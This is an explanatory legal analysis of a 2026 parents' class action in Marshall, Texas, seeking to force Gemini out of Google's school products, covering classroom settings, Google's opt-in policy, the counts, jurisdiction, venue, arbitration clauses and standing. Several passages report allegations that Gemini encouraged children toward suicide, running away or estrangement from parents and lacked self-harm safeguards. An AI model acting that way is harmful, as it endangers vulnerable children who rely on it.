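# The parents' class action to remove Google's Gemini from schools: its legal claims and the obstacles it faces

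## The lawsuit, the school products it targets and Google's November policy

On 1 December 2026, a group of parents from eight US states sued Google in the federal court in Marshall, Texas. Their suit is a class action, which a few people bring on behalf of many others in the same position. They allege that Gemini, Google's AI model and the assistant of the same name, is a defective product when Google builds it into the laptops and software that schools use. They are seeking a court order rather than money. The order would require Google to remove Gemini from its school products or, failing that, to let schools and parents decide whether children use it. No judge has ruled on any part of the suit, so its factual claims remain allegations.

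The plaintiffs are eight parents suing for themselves and 11 children. The children live in Texas, California, Georgia, New York, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Illinois and Indiana, according to Faisal (2026) in *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products*. The 146-page complaint names as defendants Google LLC, its AI unit DeepMind Technologies Limited, and Alphabet Inc., the parent company of both.

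Four organisations represent the parents and announced the suit in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). McKool Smith is a commercial trial firm with an office in Marshall, and the other three specialise in suing technology companies. Tech Justice Law helped bring the first cases against the chatbot company Character AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021, tries to apply product liability law to online platforms, and the EdTech Law Center, founded in 2023, does similar work on school technology. Tech Justice Law's director, Meetali Jain, calls the suit "a civil rights case", although most of the claims reported so far rest on state product liability, negligence and consumer protection law.

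The parents allege that Google knowingly sold defective products to schools, neglected safety in its race with OpenAI, and used its monopoly position in education to push schools into accepting AI. They list physical and psychological harms, as well as "sociocultural, political, and self-actualization harms" to a whole generation of children. Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026) quotes the parents as saying that Google's AI has encouraged children to kill themselves, run away from home and break with their parents. A North Carolina family had already sued Google earlier in the year, alleging that their daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with the company's AI on her Chromebook. The Texas parents' case is broader, because they are asking for a change to products that tens of millions of children use.

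Two figures are given for the number of pupils, more than 150 million worldwide and about 35 million in the United States. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the worldwide figure to the lawsuit and describes it as the number of students who use Google products in schools. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’*, describes the same 150 million as students and educators with access to Google's education suite. Faisal reports the American figure as the parents' count of children who use Google's products for school. Neither figure is a count of children who use Gemini, and both presumably include pupils whose schools have already switched off parts of it.

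### How Gemini reaches a pupil

The lawsuit targets what the parents call Google's "Suite of Education Products", which consists of the Chromebooks, the Chrome browser, Search and the classroom software that Google supplies to schools. Chromebooks are low-cost laptops that run Google's operating system, and according to ABC News they are in about 80% of US classrooms.

Pupils are most likely to come across Gemini through an ordinary web search. When a pupil signs in to a Chromebook with a school account and searches Google in Chrome, an AI Overview, a short answer written by Google's AI, may appear above the usual links. Search also offers AI Mode, a chatbot that takes follow-up questions. Pupils can also come across Gemini in the Gemini app, a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT, and in Google Classroom, the software teachers use to set and collect work. In Classroom, pupils under 18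 can have a Gemini tab with ready-made prompts tied to their assignments, shared class notebooks and a study aid labelled "Learn with Gemini".

School administrators manage pupils' accounts from a control panel called the Admin console. In August 2026, before Google changed its policy, its guide for administrators described the settings as follows. Google treats everyone at a primary or secondary school as under 18 unless an administrator marks them as an adult, and it restricts some services for under-18s. These pupils get Gemini in Classroom only if an administrator turns on both Gemini in Classroom itself and at least one of two other services, the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook (a study tool that works from a set of documents). If the administrator turns off both the app and the notebook, the Gemini tab disappears for under-18s. An administrator can also turn off Gemini in Classroom for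 only some pupils by putting them in a separate group.

Google told administrators in its guide that under-18s could not use Search Labs, its programme for trying experimental search features, but that AI Overviews in Search were available to them in some countries. Google gave steps in the guide for switching Gemini in Classroom on and off, but none for AI Overviews.

The parents argue that Google has built its AI so deeply into its education products that schools cannot reliably switch it off. Google's instructions describe switches for the classroom tools, which weakens the strongest version of that claim. The parents have a better argument that the switches are unreliable. One of the eight parents, a Berkeley resident who spoke anonymously in KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* (2026), described teachers having to "play Whack-a-Mole" as Google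 turned on new AI features on the district's Chromebooks. This is one parent's account of one district. To rely on it heavily in court, the parents would need records showing which features appeared, when, and whether an administrator had already tried to block them.

### The November policy

On 3 November 2026 Google announced that it would change the defaults. Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, set out the new approach on the company's blog. Chris Phillips is Google's vice president and general manager for education, as Ingham (2026), in *Parents sue Google in Texas to strip AI features from school products*, notes. The announcement covers four products:

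- Gemini
- Gemini Notebook
- Gemini in Classroom
- Google Search

All four will be "entirely off" for K-12 (kindergarten through high school) student accounts unless a school administrator enables them, according to the post quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. Phillips presented the change as a response to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and said that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms.

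Most of the anger has been about Search. Phillips told the *New York Times* that students at schools that block AI would lose access to the search engine, according to EconoTimes' *Google Makes Search and Gemini Products Opt-In for K-12 Accounts* (2026). News reports describe this condition in two ways, and the difference matters for the suit. According to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026), a school that declines Google's AI tools, "such as Classroom and Notebook", also loses Search, so a school would have to accept all the tools to keep it. Claims Journal, which carried a Bloomberg story, describes a narrower condition under which administrators who switch on Search must accept its AI features. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, a newsletter for educators, likewise describes separate controls for each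 service, with no assurance that a district could keep Search without its AI.

The narrower reading fits Google's announcement better, because Phillips listed four products for administrators to turn on. If it is right, a school could leave the Gemini app and Gemini in Classroom off, but Search would still include AI Overviews and AI Mode. To avoid generative AI entirely, the school would have to give up Google Search.

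Google is adding another AI feature, called Guided Learning, to Search at the same time. When it detects certain kinds of homework questions, it leads the pupil through the problem in steps instead of going straight to the answer. Google planned to start a pilot in selected US schools in late November and expand it over the following months.

None of the new defaults had taken effect when the parents sued. Phillips gave no date and promised schools more details "in the coming months". *Google will let schools turn off AI* (Bhatia, 2026) puts the change in 2027, and Rogelberg reports that Google plans it for early that year. The parents are therefore complaining partly about how the education products work now and partly about a policy that Google has announced but not yet carried out. Once the four products are off by default, a child will encounter Gemini through a school account only if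 an administrator has chosen to allow it, and Google will probably point to that choice. The parents answer that a school isn't choosing freely if refusing means losing Search, and Faisal reports that they call the policy insufficient.

### Can Google take the AI out of Search?

Rogelberg reports Google's position that AI is too deeply integrated into Search for the company to separate them. Google also said in a social media post that the policy gives schools "more choice, not less".

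Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the country, has nonetheless partly separated them. Its chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee in November that the district had disabled AI Mode on school-issued student devices by the start of the school year. It also disabled AI Overviews on school-issued devices in November, ABC News reports. Teachers and other staff can still use the AI features. Kelanic added, to applause, that the district was not bound to Google's products if they stopped matching its priorities.

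The district's action seems to contradict Google's statement if Google means that nobody can show pupils search results without an AI summary on top. Google may instead be referring to the AI that a search engine can use to interpret queries and rank results, which keeps running when a district hides the summary. It is unclear from the reports what method Los Angeles used, or whether it will still work once the November policy takes effect. For now, the episode helps both sides. The parents can cite it as an example of Search running in classrooms without its most visible AI features, which bears on whether Google could have designed the product differently, and Google can cite it as an example of a school district exercising control.

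In September, Los Angeles and New York City, the two largest districts, had each announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI. If Google keeps to its timetable, the policy will take effect while both moratoriums are in force, and the two districts may have to choose between their moratoriums and Google Search. Some schools are already considering other search providers, and the parents' claim that Google is coercing schools is weaker if switching is easy.

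On the day the parents sued, dozens of members of Congress published a letter that raised the same complaint and asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to investigate. The signatories, who include House Democrats Pramila Jayapal, Becca Balint and Greg Casar, argue that Google is using its dominance in search to get Guided Learning into classrooms ahead of competing tutoring products. Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, told senators the same day that the agency took the issue "very, very seriously", but would not say whether it had opened an investigation. The letter does not oblige either agency to act and has no legal effect on the parents' case.

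In a short public response to the suit, a Google spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company works with child development and education experts on tools "designed to support classroom learning—not maximize screen time or engagement". The spokesperson added that schools can manage access, set digital curfews and limit distractions, and that Google would review the claims. On safety, the company says it works with medical experts to test its models before releasing them. Google will probably emphasize school control in its defence too, because several of the parents' claims become harder to prove if the school decided to expose a child to Gemini.

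### The counts

A count is a separate legal claim in a complaint. Each count has its own elements, which the plaintiff must prove to win on it, so a judge can dismiss some counts and let others proceed. Faisal reports that the parents plead ten counts and identifies seven of them, if design defect and failure to warn are separate counts. The total and the division below are provisional because they rest on a single report from a small technology news site.

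| Count | What the parents claim, in brief |
|---|---|
| Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute | Google violated parents' constitutional right to due process |
| Product liability: design defect | Gemini's design makes the education products unreasonably dangerous |
| Product liability: failure to warn | Google gave no adequate warning of the dangers |
| Negligence | Google failed to take reasonable care |
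| Invasion of privacy | Google intruded on pupils' privacy |
| California's companion chatbot law | Google broke the state's rules for chatbots that act as companions |
| Texas's deceptive trade practices act | Google misled consumers (Texas students only) |
| Three further counts | Faisal does not identify them |

None of the seven is an antitrust claim, although the parents' lawyers stress Google's monopoly. Unless one of the other three is, the allegations about market power are only background to the parents' claims, and showing that Google tied its AI to Search would not be enough for the parents to win.

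### The stages of a federal civil case

After filing a complaint, the plaintiffs formally deliver it to each defendant. A defendant in the United States then has 21 days to respond, or 60 if it agrees to skip the formal delivery, and judges often allow more time. It can file an answer that admits or denies each allegation, but large companies usually begin with a motion to dismiss, a request to end some or all of the claims early, either because they fail even if the facts alleged are true or because the court lacks power over the defendant. A defendant must raise the second objection in its first response or lose it. It can also ask the judge to move the case to another federal court. Claims that survive go on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. In a class action the plaintiffs must also persuade the judge to certify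 the class, which lets them sue on behalf of everyone they say they represent. Either side can then seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the evidence leaves no real dispute. Whatever remains goes to trial, probably before a judge alone in this case, because the parents want court orders and not damages. The losing side can appeal. The process commonly takes years, but plaintiffs who say they cannot wait may ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues.

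## Why the parents chose Marshall, Texas, and whether the case can stay there

Marshall is a small city in East Texas, more than 1,500 miles from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Its federal courthouse belongs to the Eastern District of Texas, which also covers Tyler, Beaumont and the suburbs north of Dallas. Only one of the eight families comes from Texas, and Tech Justice Law did not explain the choice of Marshall when it announced the suit.

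The parents' lawyers have ties to Marshall. McKool Smith has an office there, and the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law sued Character AI in the same court in December 2024 for two Texas families, with Google as a co-defendant. The companies agreed to settle that case in January 2026.

Any other reasons for choosing Marshall have to be inferred. The court is best known for patent cases, and its judges set early trial dates and keep to them. Its record of large jury verdicts probably matters little here, because a suit that does not seek damages is unlikely to reach a jury. In 2025 Marshall juries ordered Samsung to pay about $279 million in one patent case and about $446 million in another. The appeals court may matter more, because appeals from Marshall go to the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans, whose judges have been receptive to parental rights claims and sceptical of large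 technology companies. Judge Rodney Gilstrap heard most of the civil cases filed in Marshall for more than a decade, but early news reports do not name the judge in this one.

The lawyers may also have wanted to avoid the federal courts in northern California, where Google usually prefers to defend itself. *K&S Secures Dismissal for Google in Gemini AI Privacy Suit* (2026), a notice from Google's lawyers at King & Spalding, reports that a California federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over Gemini's alleged tracking of private communications. But the parents' side has not avoided California entirely. According to Tech Policy Press, the EdTech Law Center is suing Google in a state court there on behalf of a ten-year-old who was sexually victimised through Discord, a chat platform she reached on a school-issued Chromebook.

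The case can stay in Marshall only if the judge has power over this type of case and over each defendant, and if the law allows the parents to sue there. Even then, Google can ask the judge to transfer the case to California.

### Power over this type of case

Federal courts can hear only the kinds of case that Congress has assigned to them, a limit called subject-matter jurisdiction. The parties cannot waive this limit, and a judge who finds at any stage that the court lacks jurisdiction must dismiss the case. The parents can try to establish jurisdiction in two ways.

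The parents' first basis for being in federal court is their Section 1983 count, because federal courts can hear claims that arise under federal law. A judge who has that count can also hear state-law claims that grow out of the same facts, which here would include negligence and product liability. The Section 1983 count can support jurisdiction even if it eventually fails, as long as it isn't frivolous. But if the judge dismisses it early, the judge may decline to keep the state claims, and the parents would then need another basis for being in federal court.

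The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 allows a federal court to hear a class action if the proposed class has at least 100 members, at least one member is a citizen of a different state from at least one defendant, and more than $5 million is at stake. The first two conditions are easy to meet. Google LLC and Alphabet are citizens of Delaware, where they are organised, and of California, where they have their headquarters, so the Texas parent satisfies the second.

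When plaintiffs ask for no money, as the parents do, judges apply the $5 million condition by putting a value on the order the plaintiffs want. The Fifth Circuit has traditionally measured that value from the plaintiff's side, as the worth of the right to be protected or the injury to be prevented. Normally this would be a problem because nobody can say what being free of Gemini is worth to one child, but the Act tells judges to add up the claims of all the class members. If the class includes the 35 million American pupils who the parents say use Google's education products, the order needs to be worth only about 14 cents per pupil. With a tenth as many pupils, it would need to be worth about $1.43 per pupil.

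Google could object that any such value is guesswork. The parents' best answer is to cite real prices, such as what a district pays for software that filters or replaces Google's. They could also cite Google's cost of rebuilding its products, though a judge in the Fifth Circuit is less certain to count that. Google is unlikely to press this objection hard, because the parents could refile in state court if the federal courts lacked power over the case, and large companies generally prefer federal court for class actions.

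### Power over Google, for each family

Personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant, is a more serious obstacle. One of its two forms, general jurisdiction, lets a court hear any claim against a company that is "at home" in the state. A corporation is nearly always at home only where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Google's offices in Austin and data centres elsewhere in Texas don't make it at home there. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that a railway with about 2,000 workers in Montana was not at home in that state.

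The parents therefore need specific jurisdiction, which requires that the defendant have deliberately done business in the state and that the claim "arise out of or relate to" that business.

Personal jurisdiction over Google should be straightforward for the Texas family to establish. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), drivers and passengers sued Ford in the states where they lived and had crashed. Ford argued that it had first sold those cars in other states. The Supreme Court ruled against Ford because it advertised, sold and serviced the same models in the states where it was sued. Google's position is weaker than Ford's was, because it supplies software to Texas schools under contract, a Texas child used that software at a Texas school, and the parents say the harm happened there. Google could argue that it merely offers the same online service nationwide.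 The Fifth Circuit has accepted a version of that argument from a news website that anyone could read, but Google has Texas school districts as customers.

The New York family's claim is very different, because their child used a New York school's account in New York and none of the events behind the claim happened in Texas. *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017) involved a similar situation. In that case, 86 Californians and 592 people from 33 other states sued a drug company together in California over a blood thinner. The company sold the drug in California, and the out-of-state patients had the same complaints as the Californians. The Supreme Court held that the California court could not hear the out-of-state patients' claims, because they had not been prescribed the drug, taken it or been injured in California, and it was not enough that other patients had.

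*Bristol-Myers* concerned a state court, and the Supreme Court left open whether the Constitution limits federal courts in the same way. That open question gives the parents only limited help, because under the federal rules of procedure a federal court's jurisdiction over defendants is usually no broader than that of the courts of the state where it sits, unless Congress has provided otherwise for the claim. Congress has done so for some terrorism cases, and the Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025). Section 1983 has no similar provision.

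Google also registered to do business in Texas, and since 2023 the Supreme Court has allowed a state to treat registration as consent to be sued there over any claim. But Texas's law, unlike Pennsylvania's, does not expressly treat registration as consent, and the Fifth Circuit decided long ago that registering in Texas is not consent.

So Google has a strong objection to the claims of seven of the eight families.

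The parents' best answer is to have the Texas family represent the class. In *Cruson v. Jackson National Life Insurance Co.* (2020), Texans sued an insurer in the Eastern District on behalf of a nationwide class. The trial judge ruled that the insurer had given up its objection to the out-of-state class members by not raising it at the start. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, holding that people in a proposed class are not yet before the court, so the insurer could not have objected to their claims until the judge certified the class. It did not decide whether *Bristol-Myers* applies to out-of-state class members, but the Seventh Circuit in Chicago has held that it does not.

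Unlike the absent class members, the eight named parents are already parties. If the seven from other states dropped out, Google would have to wait until certification to challenge the claims of everyone outside Texas. But many judges want a named plaintiff from each state whose law the class relies on, so without the Berkeley parent the count under California's companion chatbot law would probably fail.

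DeepMind Technologies Limited, a subsidiary based in the United Kingdom, raises a separate problem. It helps develop Gemini, but Google sells the education products, and courts do not usually attribute one company's business in a state to its sister company. The parents would have to show that DeepMind itself aimed its work at Texas, or that it knowingly put its model into a product bound for Texas schools, an argument the Fifth Circuit sometimes accepts. If no single state's courts can reach a foreign company, a federal rule lets a judge count its ties to the whole country, but only for claims under federal law, which in this case probably means only the Section 1983 count.

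Losing DeepMind would not seriously weaken the suit, because the parents want changes to products that Google LLC controls, and an order against Google LLC could deliver them. But they would find it harder to get DeepMind's documents. *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they rely on DeepMind research warning that AI assistants can cause "intellectual deskilling". Alphabet could raise a similar objection, since it is a holding company and does not itself supply schools.

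### Venue, and a move to California

Venue rules, which determine the federal districts where a plaintiff can sue, add little difficulty here. A plaintiff can sue where a substantial part of the events took place, so the Eastern District qualifies if the Texas child goes to school there. It also qualifies if Google does enough business in the district to be subject to personal jurisdiction there, and its contracts with local schools should be enough. A foreign defendant such as DeepMind can be sued in any district. In 2020 an appeals court found that a patent owner could not sue Google in the Eastern District, but it was applying a stricter rule that covers only patent cases.

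Even if the law allows the parents to sue in Marshall, a judge can transfer the case under section 1404(a) of the federal judicial code to another district where they could have brought it, "for the convenience of parties and witnesses, in the interest of justice". Google will probably ask for the Northern District of California, which includes Mountain View, San Jose and San Francisco.

The Fifth Circuit set out its test in *In re Volkswagen of America* (2008), a product liability case that also began in Marshall. A family had crashed on a Dallas freeway and sued Volkswagen over the car's design. The car, the witnesses and the wreckage had no connection with Marshall, 155 miles away, and the full court ordered the trial judge to send the case to Dallas. The side that wants to move must show that the other court is "clearly more convenient". The judge considers eight factors:

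- how easy it is to get at the evidence
- whether the court can compel unwilling witnesses to attend
- what attending will cost willing witnesses
- other practical problems
- how congested each court is
- which community has the stronger local interest in the dispute
- how familiar each court is with the law that applies
- whether the case would raise difficult conflicts between different states' laws

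Google has a good case on several of these. The people who built Gemini into the education products, tested it and set the defaults mostly work in California. The parents' own evidence also points to California. Stanciuc reports that they cite an internal memo in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that "things will go wrong" as the company launched its first chatbot. Former employees could be important witnesses, and a Texas court generally cannot force someone living near San Francisco to testify at a trial in Marshall. The families from New York or Indiana would have to travel whether the case is heard in Texas or California.

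The parents can answer that the documents are electronic and as easy to access in Marshall as in Mountain View, a point the Fifth Circuit has also made. They can add that a Texas court could compel testimony from Texas school administrators, who know how the switches worked in practice, but a California court could not. Texans also have a local interest in what happens in Texas classrooms.

Two later Fifth Circuit rulings reached opposite results on transfer. In *In re TikTok* (2023), a Chinese company had accused TikTok in a Texas court of copying its video-editing software. The Fifth Circuit ordered the case moved to northern California because the key witnesses were in California and China and almost nothing connected the dispute to Texas. In *In re Clarke* (2024), a dispute over a political betting market, the same court faulted a Texas judge for sending the case to Washington. It said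 the side seeking transfer must show that the gain in convenience would be significant and that it is plainly obvious the gain will materialise, so a modest saving in travel is not enough.

Google tried to move a group of states' antitrust suit over online advertising from the Eastern District to northern California. Judge Sean Jordan refused in 2021, finding that Google had not shown the California court to be clearly more convenient. That ruling helps the parents, although the plaintiffs in that case were state governments, led by Texas.

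After *Clarke*, the parents have a fair chance of keeping the case in Marshall, though a judge could reasonably rule either way. Much depends on which families remain. With all eight in the suit, the dispute looks national, and its centre is in California. If Google succeeds in removing the seven from other states, it will weaken its own argument for moving the case, because only a Texas family suing over a Texas school will be left. To avoid this, Google suggests sending all eight families' claims to California together, so that two courts don't decide the same questions.

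The parents could also oppose a transfer to California by arguing that its courts had no jurisdiction over DeepMind on 1 December. Unless everyone agrees, a judge can transfer a case only to a court where the plaintiffs could have sued all the defendants. But the parents would then be arguing that a company with few ties to California has enough ties to Texas, which is hard to believe. The judge could also separate the claims against DeepMind and transfer the rest.

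### Google's terms of service

Google may be able to move the case to California more easily through a forum clause in its contracts, a term that sets where the parties must sue. In *Atlantic Marine Construction Co. v. U.S. District Court* (2013), the Supreme Court held that when such a clause is valid, a judge deciding whether to transfer a case gives no weight to the plaintiff's choice of court or to the convenience of the parties and witnesses. The judge considers only public factors, such as court congestion and local interest, which will rarely outweigh the clause. If such a clause binds the parents, the court will almost certainly transfer the case out of Marshall.

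Schools accept the *Google Workspace for Education Terms of Service* (Google, 2025) unless they have signed a separate offline agreement, which then applies instead, so the contract can differ between districts. Google's standard business contracts have tended to leave out any choice of court when the customer is a state or local government, because public bodies often cannot agree to be sued elsewhere. If the agreements with these families' school districts follow that pattern, they contain no clause requiring lawsuits to be heard in California.

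People who open their own Google accounts accept the company's consumer terms. These terms send American users to California courts, according to two entries on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. *Governing Law and Exclusive Jurisdiction* describes the clause as requiring users to sue only in California. *Governing Law and Dispute Resolution* records that Google removed the wording about exclusive jurisdiction and Santa Clara County in April 2026, although the entry's summary still describes California as compulsory. The change matters because the *Atlantic Marine* rule applies only to a clause that makes one court compulsory. If the new wording merely permits suits in California, the ordinary transfer test applies.

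The closest cases on whether a clause can bind parents who never agreed to it mostly concern arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning*, parents in two Kansas school districts sued a company whose learning software their children had to use. The company had shown its terms, including an arbitration clause, to the districts, but the Ninth Circuit (2026) noted that there was no evidence the parents had seen or expressly agreed to them. The trial judge refused to send the parents to arbitration.

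The appeals court was less favourable to the parents. According to the law firm Miller Nash, it thought they might have tacitly accepted the terms, since their complaint quoted the terms at length and they had kept letting their children use the software. The parents replied that they had no real choice, because the schools required it. The court held that they would have to prove this, and sent the case back for a short trial on whether they had agreed. The ruling is not binding precedent even in the Ninth Circuit, and a Texas judge is free to ignore it. Still, it suggests that parents who quote a company's terms to show they are unfair may help the company argue that the parents knew about them.

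The company in that case had also relied on COPPA, the federal law on the online privacy of children under 13. The FTC rejected this argument in a brief to the trial judge, saying that COPPA and its rules do not govern whether a school's acceptance of software terms commits parents to arbitration.

Google made a similar argument in the Texas suit against Character.AI, asking the court to send parents to arbitration under the chatbot company's terms even though the parents hadn't signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). This delayed the families' case but did not fully succeed. *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge in Marshall let one child's claims go forward in court after an arbitrator found that they fell outside the arbitration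 clause.

The law is less settled on how far click-through terms bind a family that accepted them itself. In May 2026 a California federal judge held that six children had to arbitrate privacy claims against Roku, the television streaming company, because their parents had accepted its terms (National Law Review, *CLICK, AGREE, AND YOUR KIDS ARE BOUND*, 2026). By contrast, Volker's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025) cites *Bishop v. SZ DJI*, a case from the Eastern District of Texas, as an example of how hard it is to enforce such terms when a minor downloads the app.

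To decide whether a forum clause binds someone who didn't sign the contract, the Fifth Circuit asks whether that person is "closely related" to the contract. The court considers common ownership with a signer, direct benefits from the contract, and knowledge of the contract and the clause. Parents have no ownership tie to a school district and have probably never seen its agreement with Google. Google could argue that parents benefit because their children get the software, but that is a weak basis for binding a parent who objects to the software.

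The consumer terms are riskier for some parents. One told Bloomberg, in a story Claims Journal carried, that she bought a Chromebook herself so her son could do his homework online. Anyone setting up a new Chromebook has to accept Google's terms, so she may have agreed to them directly. Millions of parents have also accepted the consumer terms for their own email. The parents' best reply is that this suit is about accounts that schools create and control under a different contract, and that a mother who signs up for Gmail isn't agreeing where to sue over her son's classroom software.

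If a clause binds some of the parents but not others, the judge has to decide whether to split the case or keep it together. The Fifth Circuit allows either, depending partly on how much duplication a split would cause.

### What California would change

A transfer to California would not end the suit, and it would remove an obstacle for most of the families. Google LLC and Alphabet are at home there, so a California court can hear every family's claims against both companies, wherever the children live. A nationwide class would no longer raise the *Bristol-Myers* question for those two defendants.

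Moving the case to California would change some of the law that applies. On the constitutional claim, the judge would normally follow the Ninth Circuit instead of the Fifth, and the parents would lose whatever advantage they hoped for from the Fifth Circuit. The effect on the state-law claims depends on the reason for the move. After an ordinary transfer for convenience, the California judge would use Texas's rules for deciding which state's law governs each claim. If the case moved because of a forum-selection clause or because the Texas court lacked power over Google, the judge would use California's rules.

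If the parents' case moved to San Francisco, it would also join a line of similar cases. MLex (2025) describes a suit before Judge Richard Seeborg there in which parents accuse Google of collecting pupils' personal data without their meaningful consent. Google's defence is that the schools consented. A ruling on that defence could influence how another judge in the same courthouse views Google's argument that schools, not Google, decide what children use.

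Moving the case would probably slow it down. In the TikTok case, the trial judge took nearly a year to decide the transfer request, and the appeal added months. A similar delay here would run well past early 2027, when Google plans to introduce its new defaults, and the parents would then be challenging products whose settings had changed since they filed.

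## Whether the parents have standing to seek an order against Google

Whichever court hears the case, the parents must also show that they have standing to bring it. Federal courts can decide only real disputes, so standing requires a plaintiff to have a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and that the requested order would likely relieve. Google cannot waive this requirement, and a judge can raise it at any time.

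The parents need standing for every count and every kind of order they request. One family with standing is enough for each, so having eight families helps. If Google gets the seven families from other states out of the case, standing will depend on what happened to the Texas family and what their school is doing now.

A judge normally starts by assuming the parents' allegations are true. But Google can dispute standing with evidence early in the case, and it probably has records of each district's settings. It could use them to show that a child's school account had Gemini switched off all along.

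### What happened to the children

Press reports on the complaint mostly describe harm to pupils in general. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue Google to Block Gemini in School Education Products* (2026), the parents say that pupils hand their assignments to Gemini and so get less practice in thinking. They say Google's products may steer children towards a chatbot for guidance, including psychotherapy, instead of family, friends or health professionals. They also accuse Google of failing to make clear that its chatbots aren't human, and of lacking safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm. They point out that test scores fell in Boston, Denver and New York City after Google's AI arrived or was promoted there, and cite surveys in which the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December.

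These allegations don't give anyone standing unless they describe one of the 11 children. None of the 11 lives in Massachusetts or Colorado, so the Boston and Denver scores can't show an injury to any of them.

Two press interviews are more specific, though the same parent may have given both. The Berkeley parent told KQED that the use of generative AI in the district had grown explosively over the past year and detracted from their children's education. A mother quoted by Claims Journal is trying to stop her son from relying on AI for his schoolwork, and she worries that monitoring "every single keystroke" will damage their relationship. A judge could accept poorer learning as a concrete injury. But neither parent, as quoted, links the harm to a particular Google tool, and the complaint must make that link for at least one child.

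The Fifth Circuit considered a case without that link in *Rivera v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2002). Wyeth had withdrawn a painkiller, Duract, after some long-term users suffered liver failure. A patient who had taken it without ill effects sued for refunds on behalf of a class of people like her, saying the drug was defective and its warnings inadequate. She did not claim that Duract had hurt her, had failed to relieve her pain or might harm her later. The court ordered the case dismissed because only other patients had been injured.

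Google can say the same of any child who has used Gemini with no identifiable effect. *Rivera* is probably its best precedent on injury, since the parents also allege a defective product with inadequate warnings. But the patient in *Rivera* had stopped taking a drug that was no longer on sale, while the parents say their children are still using Gemini and being harmed by it. If the complaint supports both claims for one child, *Rivera* shouldn't bar that child's family from suing.

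The parents can also claim an injury of their own, the loss of their say in how their children are educated. The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Deanda v. Becerra* (2024) supports this claim. A Texas father challenged a federal programme under which clinics gave teenagers contraception without telling their parents. His daughters had not sought any, but the court found that he had standing because the programme took away his right under Texas law to consent to their medical care. In *Parents sue Google over Gemini AI use in US schools*, Quasim (2026) reports a similar complaint, that Google activated Gemini in schools without notifying parents.

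The comparison works only if parents have a legal right to decide what software a school uses, which is much less clear than their right to consent to medical treatment. Other courts have also been stricter about standing. In 2024, for example, the Seventh Circuit refused to hear a parents' group's challenge to a Wisconsin school district's gender identity policy because no member said the district had applied it to their child. The parents would be unwise to rely on this injury alone.

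### Why past harm is not enough

The parents seek only a court order and a declaration, both of which concern the future. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken taillight and choked him until he passed out. He sued for damages and for an order restricting chokeholds. The Supreme Court let him pursue damages but not the order, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Under *Lyons*, a child whom Gemini harmed last spring but who no longer has access to it can't get an order based on that harm, and the parents have no damages claim to pursue instead.

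*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) held that a future harm must be "certainly impending" to give a plaintiff standing. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because they feared the government would intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court found that this harm depended on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. Some of the plaintiffs had paid to travel so that they could talk in person, but the Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. The mother who monitors her son's schoolwork could face the same objection if his school has turned Gemini off. The objection is weaker if he uses it there now, because she is then responding to something that is already happening.

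The Court has since also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in some cases. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 6,332 whose reports it had not sent to businesses could not get damages, because nobody outside the company had seen the false label. But the Court said that a risk of future harm can support a request for an order to prevent it, if the risk is imminent and substantial. This helps the parents, who want to prevent harm and are not asking for compensation.

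Under these cases, a school's current settings matter more than the worst response Gemini has given a child. A pupil who searches Google for class every day and sees an AI Overview has a better basis for an order than one who had an alarming conversation with Gemini two years ago on an account that is now blocked. But the first pupil still has to show that the summaries harm them.

### Whether Google or the school is the cause

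Google's main argument on causation will probably be that schools decide what pupils use, and no school district is a defendant. A plaintiff's injury must be traceable to the defendant and cannot result from the independent choice of someone who isn't in the case.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) helps Google. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Fifth Circuit largely agreed, but the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and had begun doing so before much of the pressure, so the plaintiffs had to link particular removals to particular officials. By the same reasoning, the parents would have to show that Google's pressure made a particular school enable Gemini, but many schools may have enabled it because teachers wanted it.

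The parents' best answer to Google is that it supplies the software they call defective and its AI writes the answers that pupils read, whereas the officials in *Murthy* did not remove any posts themselves. This argument doesn't depend on proving coercion. Someone hurt by a faulty school bus can sue the manufacturer even though the district chose the bus. For standing, the parents need only show that the injury is fairly traceable to Google's conduct, which is easier than proving causation, as they must eventually do to win their negligence and product liability claims.

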